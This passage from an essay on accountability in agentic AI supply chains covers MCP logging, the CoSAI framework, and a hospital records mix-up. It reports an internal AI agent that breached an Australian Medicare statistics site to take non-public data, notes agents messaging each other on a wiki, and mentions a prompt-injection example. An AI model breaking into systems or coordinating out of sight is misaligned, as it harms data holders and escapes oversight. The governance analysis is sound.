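Such a token proves that a login system granted a permission, but not that the doctor understood the permission or wanted this particular file. If the assistant hands part of the job to an agent at another hospital, that hospital also has to trust the first one's login system. The problem is far from solved, and CoSAI promotes a podcast episode called "The Agentic Identity Problem No One Has Solved Yet".

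Control within a single organisation has improved faster than control across organisations. MCP's July 2026 version works with the systems companies already use to manage staff logins, such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that an IT department can now decide centrally which agents may use which systems, and revoke that access. The same version lets a server question a user only while it is handling a request, so every demand for approval traces back to something the user or their agent started.

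### Logs that several organisations can join

Each organisation keeps its own log in its own way. To follow one request from the doctor's screen to the model, the tool and the patient database, an investigator needs a label that appears in every log. The web standard Trace Context provides one. The first program creates a random identifier, each later program passes it on, and every log entry includes it.

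Some MCP software already passed on such identifiers. The July specification standardised the names of the fields that hold them, so software from different makers can identify those fields (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification also requires web requests to include the tool's name in a header. A hospital can therefore use a gateway between the assistant and its tools to count the calls to each tool without reading patients' data.

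The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are phasing out its built-in logging, which will keep working for at least a year. They tell developers to use standard error output for local servers, or OpenTelemetry, an open-source system for collecting records from many programs. A post on the Agentic AI Foundation's website describes the change approvingly as "MCP narrowing its responsibilities".

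This is sensible engineering, since OpenTelemetry already works well and also covers software unrelated to MCP. But it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a log. The foundation's advice for the July version leaves operators to connect their tool calls to a logging system themselves. Duraphe's complaint that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging is therefore fair about logging but overstated about tracing.

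CoSAI recommends recording the agent's identity, every tool call and its details, messages between agents, attempts to exceed the agent's limits, and every time a person overrode it. Even logs this thorough may be of little use in a dispute, because any program can pass on a false identifier, an organisation can edit its own log, and the hosting firm may refuse to show its records without a court order. Organisations need to agree beforehand on what they will keep, for how long and who may see it, especially if the logs contain medical information.

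### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Even when one company clearly controls an agent, the people it affects may not find out what it did for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as both the agent's developer and its deployer.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

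| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff found the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the site had a flaw | 88 |
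| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, so the breach matters more as a test of how quickly a warning is passed on than for the damage it did.

European manufacturers have 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. A similar duty to report breaches would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 13 August, four weeks before it did. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of runs. To give an earlier warning, it would have had to monitor its agents while they worked.

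OpenAI and the Australian government both contributed to the delay. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate, but also found that the government's procedures were not designed to recognise this kind of incident. A named contact at each organisation, which the internet's engineers recommended in 1991, would have helped.

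The review recommended that Australia consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. On 10 November the government announced that it would create a regulator and make companies report AI breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed.

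Under a reporting duty, the company still describes its own failure. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate but set the terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In another case, researchers found OpenAI agents posting messages to one another on a German wiki. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared on the site, and the company apparently chose not to disclose the episode. A regulator that could inspect the logs itself would not depend on what a company chooses to report.

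### Proposal 1: write down who does what

CoSAI's framework, published in May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its contributors include Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM (CoSAI, 2026).

In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting access to data. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding what data the chatbot could reach. Each party repairs its own part, and none can claim that the whole problem belongs to someone else.

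Writing duties down can expose gaps before anything goes wrong. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that links each actor to specific decisions, actions and omissions. It applies the method to an AI system that predicts complications of diabetes, and shows how this can reveal duties that conflict or that nobody has. The example shows that mapping duties is practical, but neither the paper nor CoSAI offers evidence that it reduces accidents.

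CoSAI also departs from its own rule by making the application developer and the agent platform share accountability for the most autonomous agents, and it expects more sharing when an AI system crosses organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance has a competing ten-layer scheme for agents. If a hospital followed one scheme and its supplier the other, each could conclude that a particular check was the other's job.

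The most serious weakness of CoSAI's framework is its lack of authority. CoSAI says the framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves these to contracts and the law. A large hospital could write the duties into its contract with the hosting firm, but it has no contract with the volunteers.

### Proposal 2: one accountable integrator

European law already tends to hold the company that assembles and sells a system responsible for all of it, while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI. The special terms that cloud companies offer British financial firms suggest that either kind of organisation can get help from its suppliers, at least if it is large.

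The integrator risks becoming what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", blamed for outputs it did not create and may not understand. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) argue that accountability can no longer centre on the application's developers, because model providers keep changing their models and only partly understand the results. They propose holding each supplier responsible for its own contribution through supplier licences, model certificates and contracts that pass assurances down the supply chain.

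An integrator could still recover its payments from a careless supplier, but a small integrator may go bankrupt first, and no integrator would recover anything from volunteers.

### Proposal 3: registries that refuse unsafe components

*Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes collections of software modules that people have certified, with reliable provenance for each, so that every hospital would not have to review the same code. The removal of careless certificate authorities shows that refusal can protect the public. GitHub rejected OX Security's test package, which shows that a registry can screen what it lists.

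But a browser checks a certificate when someone visits a website, whereas a registry checks a tool when someone publishes or downloads it. Delisting a faulty tool doesn't affect the copies that hospitals already run, unless their applications regularly check the registry to see whether a version is still approved. Certification can also miss dangers that arise only when tools are used together.

A registry strong enough to overcome these limits would have a lot of power. If the main AI applications accepted tools from only one registry, its owner could exclude competitors or charge high fees for certification, and volunteers might stop publishing tools.

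### Proposal 4: pay the stewards

Organisations that depend on a shared component can pay someone to maintain it. The Linux Foundation does this for many projects. CoSAI lets anyone join its technical work for free, and sponsors cover the costs.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. When researchers revealed a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Google, Microsoft and other companies paid for more developers through a Linux Foundation fund only after Heartbleed, as the theory of free riding would predict.

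Money can also drive away the people it is meant to support. A volunteer who fixes names in a records tool as a hobby may not want deadlines, an audit and calls from twenty hospitals. Sponsors may also want new features more than security. A steward therefore needs enough money to employ a replacement if a volunteer leaves, and rules that stop any one sponsor from setting the steward's priorities.

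### Proposal 5: pool the insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests an insurance requirement that would encourage developers of the most advanced AI to form a specialist insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Nuclear power provides a precedent. If an accident at an American reactor costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, federal law requires the operators of all large reactors to contribute, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety.

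A compensation pool for hospitals and small suppliers could pay injured patients even if the responsible party has no money. It could also charge less to members that restrict access and keep good logs.

Insurance is a good way to pay for harm, but it can make people less careful because someone else pays for most of the damage. An insurance pool can prevent this only if it inspects what its members do and sets their premiums accordingly. It also needs records of past losses to set those premiums, and the newest AI systems have a short history.

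### What went wrong at the hospital

Suppose that the hospital had kept logs with a shared identifier, and that they showed the following:

1. The doctor selected the right patient.
2. The model sent the tool that patient's full name and date of birth.
3. A clerk had once mistyped the date of birth in the patient's file, so the tool found no exact match. It returned the nearest one, a patient with the same surname on another ward.
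4. The hospital had given the tool access to every ward, so nothing blocked the file.

These records show that the model's developer, the firm that adapted it and the firm that hosted it were not at fault. The protocol steward did nothing wrong either. The volunteers chose to return the nearest match, which produced the wrong file, and the hospital's permissions let the doctor see it.

The hospital should answer to the patient because it controlled the files, chose the tool and could have prevented this disclosure with a setting. The volunteers should explain their design and correct it. The table lists the controls that would reduce the risk of a similar incident.

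| Control | Who could do it most cheaply | Who could verify it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a file only if the name and date of birth both match | The volunteers | Anyone, by testing the published code with invented patients | The hospital, by refusing to install the tool otherwise |
| Limit the tool to the wards that a doctor works on | The hospital | An outside auditor, from the permission settings | The data protection authority |
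| Compare the file with the selected patient before displaying it | The hospital, which assembled the assistant | A tester who deliberately supplies the wrong file | The data protection authority |
| Log each file, the doctor, the assistant and the shared identifier | The hospital, where the assistant connects to the tool | An auditor who compares the log with the patient database's own records | An insurer, through the premium, or the hosting firm, by refusing service |
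| Test whether the adapted model passes on patients' details correctly | The adapting firm | The hospital, by repeating the tests | The hosting firm, by refusing to host an untested model |
| Withdraw a faulty version of the tool and warn its users | The volunteers, if they know who the users are | Each user, from the version number | A registry, for new downloads; nobody, for copies already in use |

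The easiest control may not cover every case. Restricting the tool to one ward would have blocked this file, but not if both patients had been on the same ward. Exact matching and the final comparison would work in either case. Exact matching would also stop the doctor from finding the right file until someone corrected the date of birth, so the tool should display the reason it found nothing.

### The same incident under two proposals

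Under CoSAI's framework, the hospital counts as the application developer because its staff connected the model to the tool, and application developers are accountable for data connections. The assistant acts only when a doctor asks, which puts it on the second-lowest of CoSAI's six levels of autonomy. At that level, the organisation that uses the assistant keeps primary accountability for what it does. The hospital would have to document which tools the assistant may use and keep ordinary logs. In doing so, it might have noticed that the records tool could open every file.

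Now suppose instead that the hospital belongs to a group of twenty that pay a steward to maintain the tool.

| | CoSAI's division of duties | A steward that twenty hospitals fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who restricts the tool to the right wards | The hospital | The hospital |
| Who corrects the way the tool matches names | The hospital, in its own copy, unless the volunteers agree to do it | The steward's paid staff |
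| Who else receives the correction | Nobody, unless the hospital shares it | The other nineteen hospitals, and anyone else who downloads it |
| What happens to a hospital that ignores its duties | Whatever its contracts and the law provide | A reminder, then the loss of its vote |
| Who compensates the patient, if the law requires it | The hospital | The hospital |

The main difference between hospitals acting alone and acting together is whether the tool itself gets repaired. Suppose the correction would cost €40,000 to write and test and save each hospital €10,000 in expected losses. A single hospital would not pay for it. It would restrict its own assistant and leave the fault in the tool, where it could mislead a doctor somewhere else. Twenty hospitals sharing the cost would pay €2,000 each and save €200,000 between them.

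The two proposals can work together because the steward can pay a programmer, while CoSAI's table covers the permissions that the steward can't set for each hospital. Neither would reach a clinic that had downloaded the old version without registering.
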